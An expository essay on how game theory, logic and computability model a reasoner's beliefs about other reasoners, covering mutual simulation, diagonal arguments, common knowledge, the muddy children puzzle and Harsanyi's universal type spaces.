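# How formal systems represent a reasoner's beliefs about other reasoners

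## Why a reasoner has trouble modelling reasoners like itself

A reasoner is anything that holds beliefs and draws conclusions from them, such as a person or a computer program. Unlike the weather and most other things a reasoner has beliefs about, other reasoners have beliefs of their own, including some about the reasoner trying to understand them. Logicians, game theorists and computer scientists have built several formal systems to describe such beliefs. Self-reference causes problems for nearly all of these systems, which differ mostly in what their inventors gave up to avoid those problems.

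A nested belief is a belief about a belief, and a belief's order is the number of layers it has. Ann's belief that it will rain is first-order. Her belief that Bob believes it will rain is second-order, and there is no highest order. Theorists usually call a reasoner an agent if it also acts, and a player if it acts in a game, where nested beliefs are hardest to avoid.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each put down a coin at the same time. Ann gets 1 if the coins show the same side, Bob gets 1 if they differ, and the other player gets 0. Suppose Ann plans to show heads. If Bob foresees this, he will show tails. If Ann foresees that, she will switch to tails. If Bob foresees her switch, he will switch to heads, and if Ann foresees his, she will return to heads. After these four steps Ann has the plan she started with, and each step has added an order of belief.

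The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes strategic uncertainty (what the other players will do) from higher-order information (what they are thinking). In matching pennies, a player cannot work out either one without the other.

Game theory's standard answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. A best response is a strategy that does as well as any other against what the other players do. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium here, because whichever sides the players show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. An equilibrium exists only if the players can randomise. Suppose Bob shows heads with probability *q*. Ann then wins with probability *q* if she shows heads and 1 − *q* if she shows tails. If *q* is above one half, she should always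 show heads, but then Bob should always show tails, which makes *q* zero and contradicts the assumption. A similar contradiction rules out a *q* below one half. So Bob must show heads half the time in equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so must Ann.

This works as an account of which strategies are stable, but it leaves out a lot about belief. If Bob plays fifty-fifty, Ann wins half the time with either heads or tails, so her beliefs give her no reason to play fifty-fifty herself. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) add that it is unclear why players should learn to play any particular equilibrium. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) make the more basic objection that classical game theory needs an explicit list of players and treats them as special objects, when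 real players are physical things, just as rocks and clouds are. They would prefer a theory in which Ann predicts Bob the same way she predicts everything else in her surroundings.

### Two programs that run each other

The problem with that theory appears when the players are programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory and a finite program that determines each step. Some halt and give an output, while others run for ever. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine from a description of it.

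Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are Turing machines with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the exact state of the world, including the other's source code. Nothing is left to be uncertain about. The obvious program for Ann has two lines:

1. Run Bob's program and wait for its output.
2. Show the same side.

Bob's program is identical except that line 2 reads "show the opposite side". At line 1, Ann's program begins to run Bob's. The simulated copy of Bob's program then begins to run a copy of Ann's, which begins to run another copy of Bob's, and so on. Neither program ever reaches line 2, and faster hardware only adds simulations more quickly. Wyeth and colleagues find the same problem in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley will think that Vizzini thinks.

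This failure does not depend on the payoffs. If Bob's second line were "show the same side", two heads or two tails would be a good outcome for both programs, but the run would still never end. A similar problem can arise without reading source code. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies players who get information about each other's behaviour directly, through simulation, and they also face a potentially infinite recursion.

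The endless simulation is partly a fault of the method, and a cleverer method than brute simulation might avoid it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) addresses the same regress, which arises when two programs simulate each other, by replacing simulation with proof.

### A program that does the opposite

No improvement in method helps against a contrarian. Suppose a programmer has written Predictor, which takes the source code of any program, always finishes, and outputs "heads" or "tails" as its forecast of what that program will show. Somebody else now writes Contrarian:

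1. Obtain your own source code.
2. Run Predictor on it.
3. Show the opposite of the forecast.

Contrarian finishes because Predictor does, and it shows the opposite of what Predictor forecast. Predictor is therefore wrong about Contrarian, however Predictor works. It can avoid being wrong only by giving no answer in some cases, and then Contrarian makes no move.

This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds an object which does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts it will do. *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) uses almost the same machine to prove that no program can decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine accepts the input.

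A more powerful predictor still has this problem. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A halting oracle, for instance, reveals whether any given ordinary program will ever stop, and a machine with access to one can predict every ordinary program. But a contrarian may have access to the oracle too, and Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another machine of its own kind.

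Predictor still fails if it forecasts probabilities instead. A probabilistic program can flip coins as it runs, so it has a probability of showing heads where an ordinary program has a definite output. Suppose Predictor outputs a probability *p* that Contrarian will show heads, and Contrarian shows tails if *p* is at least one half and heads otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least one half. For example, if Predictor forecasts 0.5, the true probability of heads is 0, and if it forecasts 0.49, the true probability is 1.

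The problem comes from the jump in Contrarian's response at one half. If the program instead showed heads with probability 1 − *p*, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. That value is a fixed point, meaning that the program's response to it is the same value. Any response that varies continuously with the forecast has at least one fixed point, because an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. Reflective oracles, which may answer at random in borderline cases, restore a fixed point where a jump would have removed it.

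### How a sentence or a program can refer to itself

Line 1 of Contrarian is legitimate, even though a program that contained its own source code would seem to have to be longer than itself. Two theorems, one about sentences and one about programs, show that this kind of self-reference is possible.

A formal system is a precisely defined language with axioms and rules of proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Its sentences are about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to use them to talk about sentences too. He assigned a number to each symbol and, by a fixed rule, to each formula and each proof. "This formula has a proof" then becomes a claim about how two numbers are related. The formula's number is used to refer to the formula, much as quotation marks are used to refer to a sentence in English.

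The fixed-point lemma (also called the diagonalisation lemma) concerns any property that a formula *A*(*x*) of such a system can express. For every such property there is a sentence *D* for which the system proves

*D* ↔ *A*(⌜*D*⌝),

where ⌜*D*⌝ stands for the code number of *D*. In words, *D* holds exactly when *D* itself has the property. The proof, which Raatikainen (2015), in *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, sets out in full, turns on one mechanical operation: putting a number into a formula in place of its variable. Let *B*(*x*) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting the number *x* into formula number *x* has property *A*". This formula has a code number too; call it *k*. Now put *k* into *B*. The result, *B*(*k*), is about the sentence that results from putting *k* into formula number *k*. Formula number *k* is *B*, so that sentence is *B*(*k*) itself,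 and *B*(*k*) is the *D* that the lemma promises.

English can manage the same thing without the word "this", by a device of the philosopher W. V. Quine's:

"Has sixteen words when preceded by its quotation" has sixteen words when preceded by its quotation.

The sentence is about itself, and counting confirms that it is true. Self-reference alone is harmless. Problems arise when the property a sentence attributes to itself involves being true, provable or believed.

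Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem is the counterpart for programs. Keller's informal version is that a program can have access to its own code. Two lines of Python show how.

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

When run, these lines print exactly their own text. The text stored under the name *s* is a template with a gap in it (the %r), and the second line fills the gap with a quotation of the template. This is the same step as putting *k* into formula number *k*. To write Contrarian, a programmer only has to pass the finished text to Predictor instead of printing it. The method also works for pairs, so two programs can each have the other's source code. Barasz and colleagues use the word "quining" for both the sentence version and the program version.

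### Scriven, Lewis and Richardson

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes a chooser who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option he gets. Announcing a prediction can defeat it, and the usual remedy is to keep it secret. Scriven argues that secrecy may not help. Suppose the chooser has all the information the predictor is using and can calculate what follows from it before he must choose. If the information implies that he will take option *m*, he can work that out too and take something else. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none, so Scriven concludes that the predictor cannot derive a correct prediction from it, even in secret.

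Choosing at random would give the chooser some protection, since with *n* options a predictor would be right only one time in *n*. If the chooser instead duplicates the prediction and then violates it, the predictor is never right. Forecasting frequencies instead of single choices doesn't help, because a chooser told that he picks from the first half of the list 30% of the time can make it 70%. Scriven compares the result to Gödel's theorem. More knowledge makes new predictions possible, but at every stage some predictions remain impossible.

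Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, quickly reject the obvious reply that the predictor should work out a prediction and then reverse it. However often the predictor reverses himself, he must end with some final prediction, and the chooser duplicates that one. Their own objection is about whether both have time to finish their calculations. Scriven's failure of prediction is interesting only if the predictor has done all the calculation he needs, and Scriven can't show that it occurs unless the chooser, whom they call the avoider, has done enough too. But how much each needs to do depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can have done enough at once the Compatibility Premise, and they see no reason to believe it.

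The premise that the predictor and the avoider can both do enough computation is false when each has to simulate the other. Each would need to take at least one more step than the other, which is impossible. If the predictor finishes and the avoider doesn't, the prediction stands. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess. Lewis and Richardson suspect that ordinary language hides the problem. "Both can do enough" may sound right because some predictor can outlast any given avoider and some avoider can outlast any given predictor, but it doesn't follow that both can do enough against each other.

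Lewis and Richardson also consider an avoider with no limit on his calculating, who delays his choice until he has either duplicated the prediction or found that the predictor cannot finish. That avoider would be unpredictable. But if avoiders can be unlimited, so can predictors, and two unlimited calculators who never satisfy the Compatibility Premise would calculate for ever. Lewis and Richardson do not grant that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

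Scriven wanted to show that some chooser is beyond every possible predictor, but Lewis and Richardson have the stronger case against him. Contrarian supports their case because, although it defeats Predictor, a second program can easily forecast it by running it to the end. Lewis and Richardson do concede a weaker claim, which is the diagonal argument: for any predictor, there is some avoider it cannot predict. This is still a problem for a theory of reasoners, because describing two equally able reasoners, each with a correct model of the other, requires a predictor that succeeds against its equals.

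Scriven's paper also discusses a case in which public prediction does work. The economist Herbert Simon had shown that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact election forecast that comes true even though voters react to it. The pollster looks for a figure that the reaction leaves unchanged, which is again a fixed point. Scriven replied that a bloc of voters might change sides the moment the forecast crossed 50%. As an invented example, suppose a candidate has 55% support, and a tenth of the electorate will desert the candidate if the forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then produces a vote of 45%, and any forecast of 50% or less produces 55%, so no forecast is correct. The voters' response has the same jump as Contrarian's.

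### Binmore's perfectly rational machines

The economist Ken Binmore brought the problem into game theory. In a passage of Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, the players are Turing machines that exchange their code numbers before play begins. A perfectly rational machine ought to be able to predict its opponents, since it has every detail of their design, and a universal Turing machine can do so by running them. But Binmore argues that no machine can forecast its opponents without error while it is playing against them. It cannot wait for them to finish, as an onlooker could, because they are also waiting for it.

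Binmore, in a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, rejects the solution of having each player assume that the others reason exactly as it does. He compares such a player to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he played correctly and would have won if his opponents had too. Rational behaviour should include the ability to exploit bad play, and therefore the ability to model reasoners unlike oneself.

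Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, take a somewhat similar approach and reach a more hopeful result. They write down the premises and inference steps that players share, and ask what follows. The players can establish that rationality permits some strategies and forbids others. Cubitt and Sugden keep their account consistent by accepting that players can establish neither for the remaining strategies.

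### The prisoner's dilemma

In matching pennies no pair of definite predictions is consistent. In the prisoner's dilemma there can be too many. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and the payoffs are as follows, with Ann's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Ann therefore does better by defecting whatever Bob does. The same is true for Bob, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

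Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that rational players should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In J. V. Howard's version of the argument, quoted by Barasz and colleagues, a player reasons that the other player is very similar and in the same situation, so will make the same decision, just as two good students given the same sum get the same answer. Each player gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate, so the player concludes that cooperating is better. Binmore thought cooperation here was irrational. Barasz and colleagues note that the argument is controversial if it rests on similarity alone, and they ask what happens if each player can also predict, to some extent, what the other will do.

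Suppose each player cooperates exactly when it predicts that the other will. "Both cooperate" and "both defect" are then both consistent, since each player's prediction comes true in either case. The rule therefore has two fixed points and does not determine which one the players reach. If one player expects cooperation and the other expects defection, the first cooperates and gets 0, while the second defects and gets 3.

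### Uncertainty about the other player

In most real situations, Ann does not have Bob's source code and can only guess at it. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the hypotheses before any evidence comes in. Each observation then shifts probability towards the hypotheses under which it was more likely. Say Ann's prior gives probability ½ to "Bob always shows heads" and ½ to "Bob flips a fair coin", and Bob shows heads three times running. That run has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and ⅛ under the second. Because Ann started with equal probabilities, her new ones are in the ratio 8 to 1, so she now believes with probability 8/9 that Bob always shows heads.

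If Ann's prior gives a hypothesis about Bob probability zero, nothing Bob does can raise it. If Bob is learning about Ann by the same method, the true hypothesis about him is that he is a Bayesian with a prior over players like her, so her prior must give that hypothesis a probability above zero. Choosing a prior therefore involves the same circularity that stopped the two simulators, because Ann's prior must cover players like Bob, whose priors cover players like her.

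### Three ways to write a belief down

Whether a theory can contain that circle depends a good deal on how it defines a belief. For example, Ann may believe that Bob believes his coin will land heads.

The oldest tradition in game theory represents beliefs using sets of states. Each state specifies every relevant fact, and Bob believes "heads" if the coin lands heads in every state he cannot rule out. Ann believes that Bob believes this if he believes it in every state she cannot rule out. Such a model records what players believe but not how they came to believe it, which is Cubitt and Sugden's main criticism of Robert Aumann's influential version. Self-reference enters because the states must also specify what everyone believes about the states.

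Logicians more often represent beliefs as sets of sentences. Bob's beliefs are the sentences he accepts, and Ann accepts a sentence that refers to one of his by its code number. This distinguishes beliefs that a set of states cannot, because Bob may accept only one of two sentences that are true in exactly the same states. Logicians can also use the fixed-point lemma to construct a sentence that is true exactly when Bob does not believe it.

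In the computational tradition, a belief is the output of a program. Bob believes "heads" if his program returns "heads" when given the question, and Ann's belief about Bob is what her program returns when given a question about his program. Forming a belief therefore takes time and follows a procedure, and Contrarian is one of the programs that somebody may ask about.

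## Beliefs about beliefs as possible worlds and types

Robert Aumann brought the set-of-states approach into game theory in his 1976 paper *Agreeing to Disagree*. Logicians call the states possible worlds. A possible-worlds model is a set of these worlds with a record of which ones each reasoner cannot rule out.

### Worlds and partitions

In Aumann's version the record is a partition, which divides the worlds into cells that do not overlap. At any world, Ann can rule out every world outside the cell she is in, and none inside it. An event is a set of worlds, such as all the worlds where it rains. Ann knows an event *E* at world *w* if every world she cannot tell from *w* lies in *E*. Writing Π<sub>a</sub>(*w*) for her cell at *w*, the event that Ann knows *E* is

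*K*<sub>a</sub>(*E*) = {*w* : Π<sub>a</sub>(*w*) ⊆ *E*}.

The operator *K*<sub>a</sub> turns the event *E*, "it rains", into the event "Ann knows that it rains". This event is also a set of worlds, so Bob's operator applies to it, and *K*<sub>b</sub>(*K*<sub>a</sub>(*E*)) is the event that Bob knows that Ann knows *E*. Repeating this step gives knowledge of every order.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five properties that knowledge always has in such a model:

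- If *E* implies *F*, anyone who knows *E* knows *F*.
- Knowing *E* and knowing *F* amounts to knowing "*E* and *F*".
- Whatever someone knows is true.
- Anyone who knows *E* knows that they know it.
- Anyone who does not know *E* knows that they do not.

The last two hold because Ann is in the same cell at every world she considers possible, so she must be certain which cell she is in.

A partition cannot represent false beliefs, so models of belief usually use a looser structure called an accessibility relation. It can be drawn as arrows from each world to the worlds that a reasoner considers possible there. Suppose there are two worlds, wet and dry, and Bob's arrows from both lead only to dry. In the wet world, he wrongly believes that it is dry. Two conditions on the arrows keep his beliefs consistent and preserve all the properties above except truth. Every world must have at least one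 arrow leaving it, and if an arrow leads from *w* to *v*, Bob must consider the same worlds possible at *v* as at *w*.

### A missing world

The encyclopedia illustrates the partition model with a coordination game. Ann plays *u* or *d*, and Bob plays *l* or *r*. Both get 3 if they play *u* and *l*, both get 1 if they play *d* and *r*, and otherwise both get nothing. The obvious model has one world for each pair of choices:

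| | Bob plays *l* | Bob plays *r* |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays *u*** | *w*₁ | *w*₃ |
| **Ann plays *d*** | *w*₂ | *w*₄ |

Suppose the players have chosen but have not seen each other's choices. Ann's cells are then the rows of the table, and Bob's are the columns. Let *U* be the event that Ann plays *u*. Bob does not know *U* at any of the four worlds, because each column contains a world where Ann plays *d*. Ann therefore knows at all four worlds that Bob does not know *U*.

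Nothing in the story justifies this last piece of knowledge. Ann might have good reason to suspect that Bob has found out what she chose. To allow for that, the modeller can add a fifth world, *w*₅, with the same choices as *w*₁. Bob can tell *w*₅ from every other world, so he knows *U* there, but Ann cannot tell it from *w*₁ or *w*₃. At *w*₁ Bob still doesn't know Ann's choice, but Ann no longer knows this, because her cell now includes *w*₅, where he does know it.

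The worlds *w*₁ and *w*₅ differ only in what Bob knows, so listing the possible outcomes is not enough to list the worlds. The enlarged model still assumes, for example, that at *w*₁ Bob knows that Ann does not know he will play *l*, and removing that assumption may require more worlds. The universal models described below are motivated by the question of whether such additions can ever end.

### Common knowledge

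Let *K*(*E*) be the event that everyone knows *E*. Aumann called *E* common knowledge if *E* is true, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end:

*CK*(*E*) = *E* ∩ *K*(*E*) ∩ *K*(*K*(*E*)) ∩ …

A second definition replaces the infinite list with a fixed point. Common knowledge of *E* is the largest event *X* for which

*X* = *K*(*E* ∩ *X*).

In words, *X* holds exactly when everyone knows both *E* and *X*. The word "largest" is necessary because the empty event also solves the equation. The definition is circular, but unlike Contrarian's circle it always has a solution. Making an event larger never reduces the set of worlds at which everyone knows it, and an operation with that property always has a largest fixed point. Contrarian's response lacks this property because a higher forecast of heads makes heads less likely.

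In *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model*, Fukuda (2020) uses a version that also covers beliefs. An event is publicly evident if everyone believes it whenever it is true, as with an announcement to a full room. *E* is common belief if some publicly evident event is true and guarantees that everyone believes *E*. This always implies the infinite list (everyone believes *E*, everyone believes that everyone believes *E*, and so on). The converse holds if, whenever everyone believes each event in a sequence, everyone also believes all of them together.

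In a partition model, *E* is common knowledge if it holds at every world reachable from the actual one, where each step goes from one world to another that some player cannot tell from it. In the four-world model, Ann cannot tell *w*₁ from *w*₃, Bob cannot tell *w*₃ from *w*₄, and Ann cannot tell *w*₄ from *w*₂. All four worlds are therefore reachable from *w*₁, so only what is true at all of them is common knowledge, including Bob's ignorance of Ann's choice.

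### The muddy children

A well-known puzzle shows what common knowledge adds to knowledge. Three children, Ann, Bob and Carol, can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Ann and Bob have mud on their foreheads and Carol does not. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether any child knows if their own forehead is muddy. It is common knowledge that the children all answer at once, tell the truth and reason perfectly.

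There are eight possible worlds. Write MMC for the actual one, where Ann is muddy, Bob is muddy and Carol is clean. Each child's cell contains two worlds, which differ only in the state of that child's own forehead. Every public event then deletes worlds:

| Event | Worlds deleted | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| The father's announcement | CCC | MCC, CMC, CCM, MMC, MCM, CMM, MMM |
| No child knows at the first question | MCC, CMC, CCM | MMC, MCM, CMM, MMM |
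| Only Ann and Bob know at the second question | MCM, CMM, MMM | MMC |

At MCC, Ann would have seen two clean foreheads and known at once that she was muddy. Nobody spoke up at the first question, so MCC is not the actual world, and the same reasoning rules out CMC and CCM. Ann could not tell MMC from CMC before, so she now knows that she is muddy, and Bob knows that he is by the same reasoning. Carol cannot tell MMC from MMM until she hears the other two answer. At MMM nobody would have known yet, so she learns from their answers that she is clean.

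Each child could already see a muddy forehead, but the father's announcement made it common knowledge that someone was muddy. Before he spoke, Ann could not rule out CMC, and at CMC Bob would have seen two clean foreheads and been unable to rule out CCC. Ann therefore knew that someone was muddy, but not that Bob knew it. If all three children had been muddy, everyone would have known that everyone knew someone was muddy, but no one would have known that everyone knew this. In general, *k* muddy children discover that they are muddy at the *k*th question.

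### Harsanyi's types

A partition records which worlds Ann considers possible, but not how likely she thinks each one is. One remedy is to add a prior over the worlds. Suppose that in the four-world model the prior probabilities of *w*₁ to *w*₄ are ½, ⅛, ⅛ and ¼. If Ann plays *u*, she is at *w*₁ or *w*₃, so she believes with probability ⅘ that Bob plays *l*. She also has beliefs about his beliefs, since he gives *u* a probability of ⅘ if he plays *l* and ⅓ if he plays *r*. According to the encyclopedia, in any finite model each player's beliefs can be generated by some prior, though different players may need different priors.

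John Harsanyi had already found a more direct method in a three-part paper of 1967–68 on games whose players may not know each other's payoffs, information or available strategies. The difficulty was what he called an "infinite regress of reciprocal expectations". A full account of Ann's beliefs seemed to need one probability distribution over the facts, another over Bob's beliefs about the facts, another over his beliefs about hers, and so on. Economists call this sequence a belief hierarchy. Harsanyi avoided writing it out by giving each player a set of types. Each type is a label paired with a single probability distribution over the facts and the other players' types.

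*Epistemic Game Theory* (Siniscalchi 2007) gives a small example that can be read as a game of matching pennies. Ann has two possible types, A1 and A2, and Bob has two, B1 and B2. Each row below gives one type's probability distribution over the other player's move and type.

| Ann's type | Heads, B1 | Heads, B2 | Tails, B1 | Tails, B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

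| Bob's type | Heads, A1 | Heads, A2 | Tails, A1 | Tails, A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Type A1's first-order belief is the probability she assigns to each side of Bob's coin, summed over his types. She is certain that he will show heads.

We find her second-order belief by looking up the first-order beliefs of the types she thinks Bob may have. She is certain that he is B1, and B1 assigns probability 0.5 each to her showing heads and tails. So A1 is certain that Bob will show heads and that he thinks she is equally likely to show either side.

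B1 gives probability 0.5 to Ann's being A2 and showing heads, and 0.5 to her being A1 and showing tails. A2 gives probability 0.7 to Bob's showing tails, and A1 is certain that he will show heads. So at the third order, A1 is certain that Bob gives probability 0.5 to "Ann shows heads and thinks I will show tails with probability 0.7" and 0.5 to "Ann shows tails and is certain I will show heads". The calculation can continue to any order, so these four rows of numbers specify four infinite hierarchies of beliefs.

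B1 also illustrates why a second-order belief must cover choices and beliefs jointly. Ann wins by matching, so she should show whichever side she expects from Bob. B1 is certain that she will show the opposite side. If the 0.5s in his row moved to "heads, A1" and "tails, A2", he would be certain that she chooses rationally. His separate beliefs about her choice and about her expectations would be the same in both cases. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, use a similar pair of cases to show that an analyst who knows only the separate beliefs cannot tell whether one player thinks the other is rational.

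### A space of all types

A modeller who writes down two types for each player rules out every other belief the players might hold, just as the four-world model ruled out Ann's suspicion of Bob. Meier (2006), in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, points out that type spaces would be problematic in theory if all of them excluded some beliefs. A universal type space would solve this problem, because every other type space fits into it without any change in the players' beliefs.

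Such a space has to satisfy a circular requirement. Each of Ann's types must correspond to a probability distribution over the facts and Bob's types, every such distribution must belong to one of her types, and the same must hold for Bob. If *S* is the set of facts, *T* the set of types, and Δ(*X*) the set of probability distributions over *X*, the requirement for two players in the same position is

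*T* ≅ Δ(*S* × *T*),

where ≅ means that the two sides match one to one.

Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, proved that a solution exists by starting from the belief hierarchies that types are meant to represent. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel later gave a simpler version of the construction, which Siniscalchi sets out in four steps.

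1. Form every possible hierarchy. A first-order belief is a distribution over *S*. A second-order belief is a distribution over pairs, each made up of a fact and a first-order belief of the other player. Each further order adds the other player's beliefs of the order below.
2. Keep only the coherent hierarchies. Ann's second-order belief also implies probabilities for the facts alone, and these must equal her first-order belief. If she gives heads 0.9 at the first order and 0.6 at the second, she has no definite belief about heads. The same condition applies at every order.
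3. Turn each coherent hierarchy into one distribution. A theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov's assembles a sequence of distributions that agree with each other into a single distribution over the whole infinite sequence. Each coherent hierarchy of Ann's thus becomes a distribution over the facts and Bob's hierarchies.
4. Remove hierarchies that allow for incoherence in others. Ann may be coherent herself but give some probability to Bob's being incoherent. Delete those hierarchies, then the ones that give some probability to a hierarchy just deleted, and so on for ever.

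The hierarchies that remain are the types of the universal space. Each is a distribution over the facts and the other player's remaining hierarchies, and every such distribution is included. Ann's type now consists of her beliefs instead of being an arbitrary label.

Later authors relaxed Mertens and Zamir's assumptions about the mathematical structure of *S*. Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet removed the need for topology in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*. Guarino (2022) did the same in *Topology-Free Type Structures with Conditioning Events* for players who also have beliefs conditional on events.

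The universal space is too large to use directly. Its second level already consists of distributions over a continuum, and *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on pricing information, calls the space the correct general answer but "useless for computation". However, Mertens and Zamir prove that models with finitely many worlds can approximate any game of this kind.

### Why the circle closes for probabilities

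It is surprising that *T* ≅ Δ(*S* × *T*) has a solution. Suppose a type were instead the set of combinations of facts and opponent's types that the player considers possible. If the space contained every such belief, Ann would have at least as many types as there are sets of Bob's types. Georg Cantor proved, by the original diagonal argument, that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. Ann would therefore have more types than Bob, and by the same reasoning Bob would have more types than Ann, which is impossible.

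Probabilities avoid this problem because a distribution only has to cover the measurable sets, which one can build in countably many steps from simple events such as "Bob gives heads a probability of at least 0.7". In the spaces that Brandenburger and Dekel use, countably many numbers are enough to determine a distribution, so there are no more distributions than real numbers, however many subsets there are. The two sides of the equation can therefore be the same size. The drawback is that players have no beliefs about sets that are not measurable.

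Cantor's argument rules out a model that contains every set as a possible belief. Heifetz and Samet (1998) proved in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* that a weaker requirement, a partition model into which every other partition model fits, also cannot be met if there are at least two players and two possible facts.

They trace the difference between knowledge and probability to continuity. Suppose Bob has thought of a whole number, and Ann knows only that he has. She does not know, for any particular *n*, that the number is at most *n*, but she does know that it is at most *some* *n*. So her knowledge about each event in the sequence does not determine her knowledge about their union. This cannot happen with ordinary probabilities, because if she is certain that Bob has a number, the probability she gives to "at most *n*" must approach 1 as *n* grows. A player's probabilistic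 beliefs about all the finite orders therefore determine the player's beliefs about the whole hierarchy, whereas knowledge at every finite order can leave some knowledge about the hierarchy undetermined.

Heifetz and Samet exploit the gap with a story about two drinkers and a coin. At each step, each player is either sober or drunk. A player who is sober at step 0 knows how the coin landed. A player who is sober at any later finite step knows whether the other was sober at the step before. Both players are addicts, so each eventually stays drunk for all the remaining finite steps.

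The steps then continue past the finite ones. A player who is sober at the first infinite step knows whether the other's final lapse began at an even or an odd step. No amount of finite-order knowledge could have revealed this, because the player has been drunk since his own lapse and cannot exclude that the other held out longer, in which case the other's lapse may have begun at either kind of step. The next step concerns whether the other was sober at the first infinite step, and a new gap opens each time the steps pass another infinite stage.

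Heifetz and Samet define a model's rank as the number of steps it takes before nothing new appears. They show that a model never fits into one of lower rank, and that there are models of every rank, including every infinite one. No model is therefore universal, because there is always another of higher rank that does not fit into it. According to Siniscalchi, Martin Meier extended the result in 2005 to more general models of possibility, where beliefs may be false.

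Meier's 2006 paper helps to separate the two explanations, the limit on events and continuity. It concerns probabilities that are only finitely additive, which lack the continuity that Heifetz and Samet describe. A universal space still exists if the modeller restricts which sets count as events, but an adaptation of the drinkers' story shows that there is none if every set must count. Continuity is therefore not essential, as long as something else limits the events. The same is true of knowledge. *The existence of universal qualitative belief spaces* (Fukuda 2024) constructs a largest model for beliefs of any kind, including knowledge, and *The Hierarchical construction of a universal qualitative belief space* (Fukuda 2025) builds one from hierarchies, much as Mertens and Zamir did. These results are consistent with Heifetz and Samet's theorem, which covers only models where every set of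 worlds is an event. The Brandenburger–Keisler theorem concerns a harder case, in which the players' beliefs must include everything they can express in a given language.

### Knowing every consequence

The first of the five properties of knowledge has an unwelcome result, which philosophers call logical omniscience. If *E* implies *F*, every world in *E* is also in *F*, so anyone who knows *E* knows *F*, however long it would take to prove *F* from *E*. A mathematical truth holds at every world, so everybody knows every theorem. Probabilistic types have the same problem, because a type that is certain of *E* is certain of every event that contains *E*.

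For reasoners that are programs, this assumes away the main difficulty. If Ann knows Bob's source code, and the code determines that he shows heads, then he shows heads at every world she considers possible, so she knows it without running the code. The endless simulation never begins because the model includes no computation. Contrarian causes no breakdown either. If Bob shows the opposite of whatever Ann knows he will show, a world where she knows his choice would be contradictory, so the model contains no such world.

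One common reply is that the model describes the information a reasoner has, whether or not the reasoner has worked out what follows from it. Ann then "knows" a theorem only in the sense that no further facts about the world would help her decide it. Another reply is that perfect logic is a useful idealisation. Fukuda assumes it in a 2020 paper to separate questions about the model from questions about reasoning ability. Dekel and Siniscalchi defend a related assumption, that rationality is common belief, as a useful but unrealistic benchmark, like perfect competition in economics.

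Other theorists change the model. The logician Jaakko Hintikka defended adding impossible worlds, where the laws of logic fail, so that a reasoner who has not noticed a contradiction can consider such a world possible. *Unawareness of Theorems* (Galanis 2007) describes agents who are unaware of some theorems. Their unawareness also affects how they reason about others, so two agents can disagree about whether a third knows something, which is impossible in the standard model. The theorems that rule out trade between rational agents no longer hold.

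The idealisation of perfect reasoning is least convincing when it extends to beliefs about others. In the muddy children puzzle, Ann deletes CMC, the world where only Bob is muddy, because Bob would have spoken up there. If she thinks he may be slow at logic, his silence at the first question doesn't rule out that world, and she never learns that she is muddy. Allowing for imperfect reasoners makes the model more realistic but removes many of the inferences that made it useful.

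### Whether the players know the model

Ann's second-order knowledge depends on Bob's partition. To work out *K*<sub>a</sub>(*K*<sub>b</sub>(*E*)), the modeller uses Bob's cells to find the worlds where he knows *E*, then checks whether Ann's cell lies inside that set. This assumes that Ann knows Bob's cells, and repeating the step assumes that Bob knows she does. Aumann accepted this, writing in a 1987 passage quoted by Fukuda that "the model itself must be assumed common knowledge" if the analysis is to make sense. But events in the model are sets of worlds, and it is not obvious that "Bob's partition is such-and-such" is an event.

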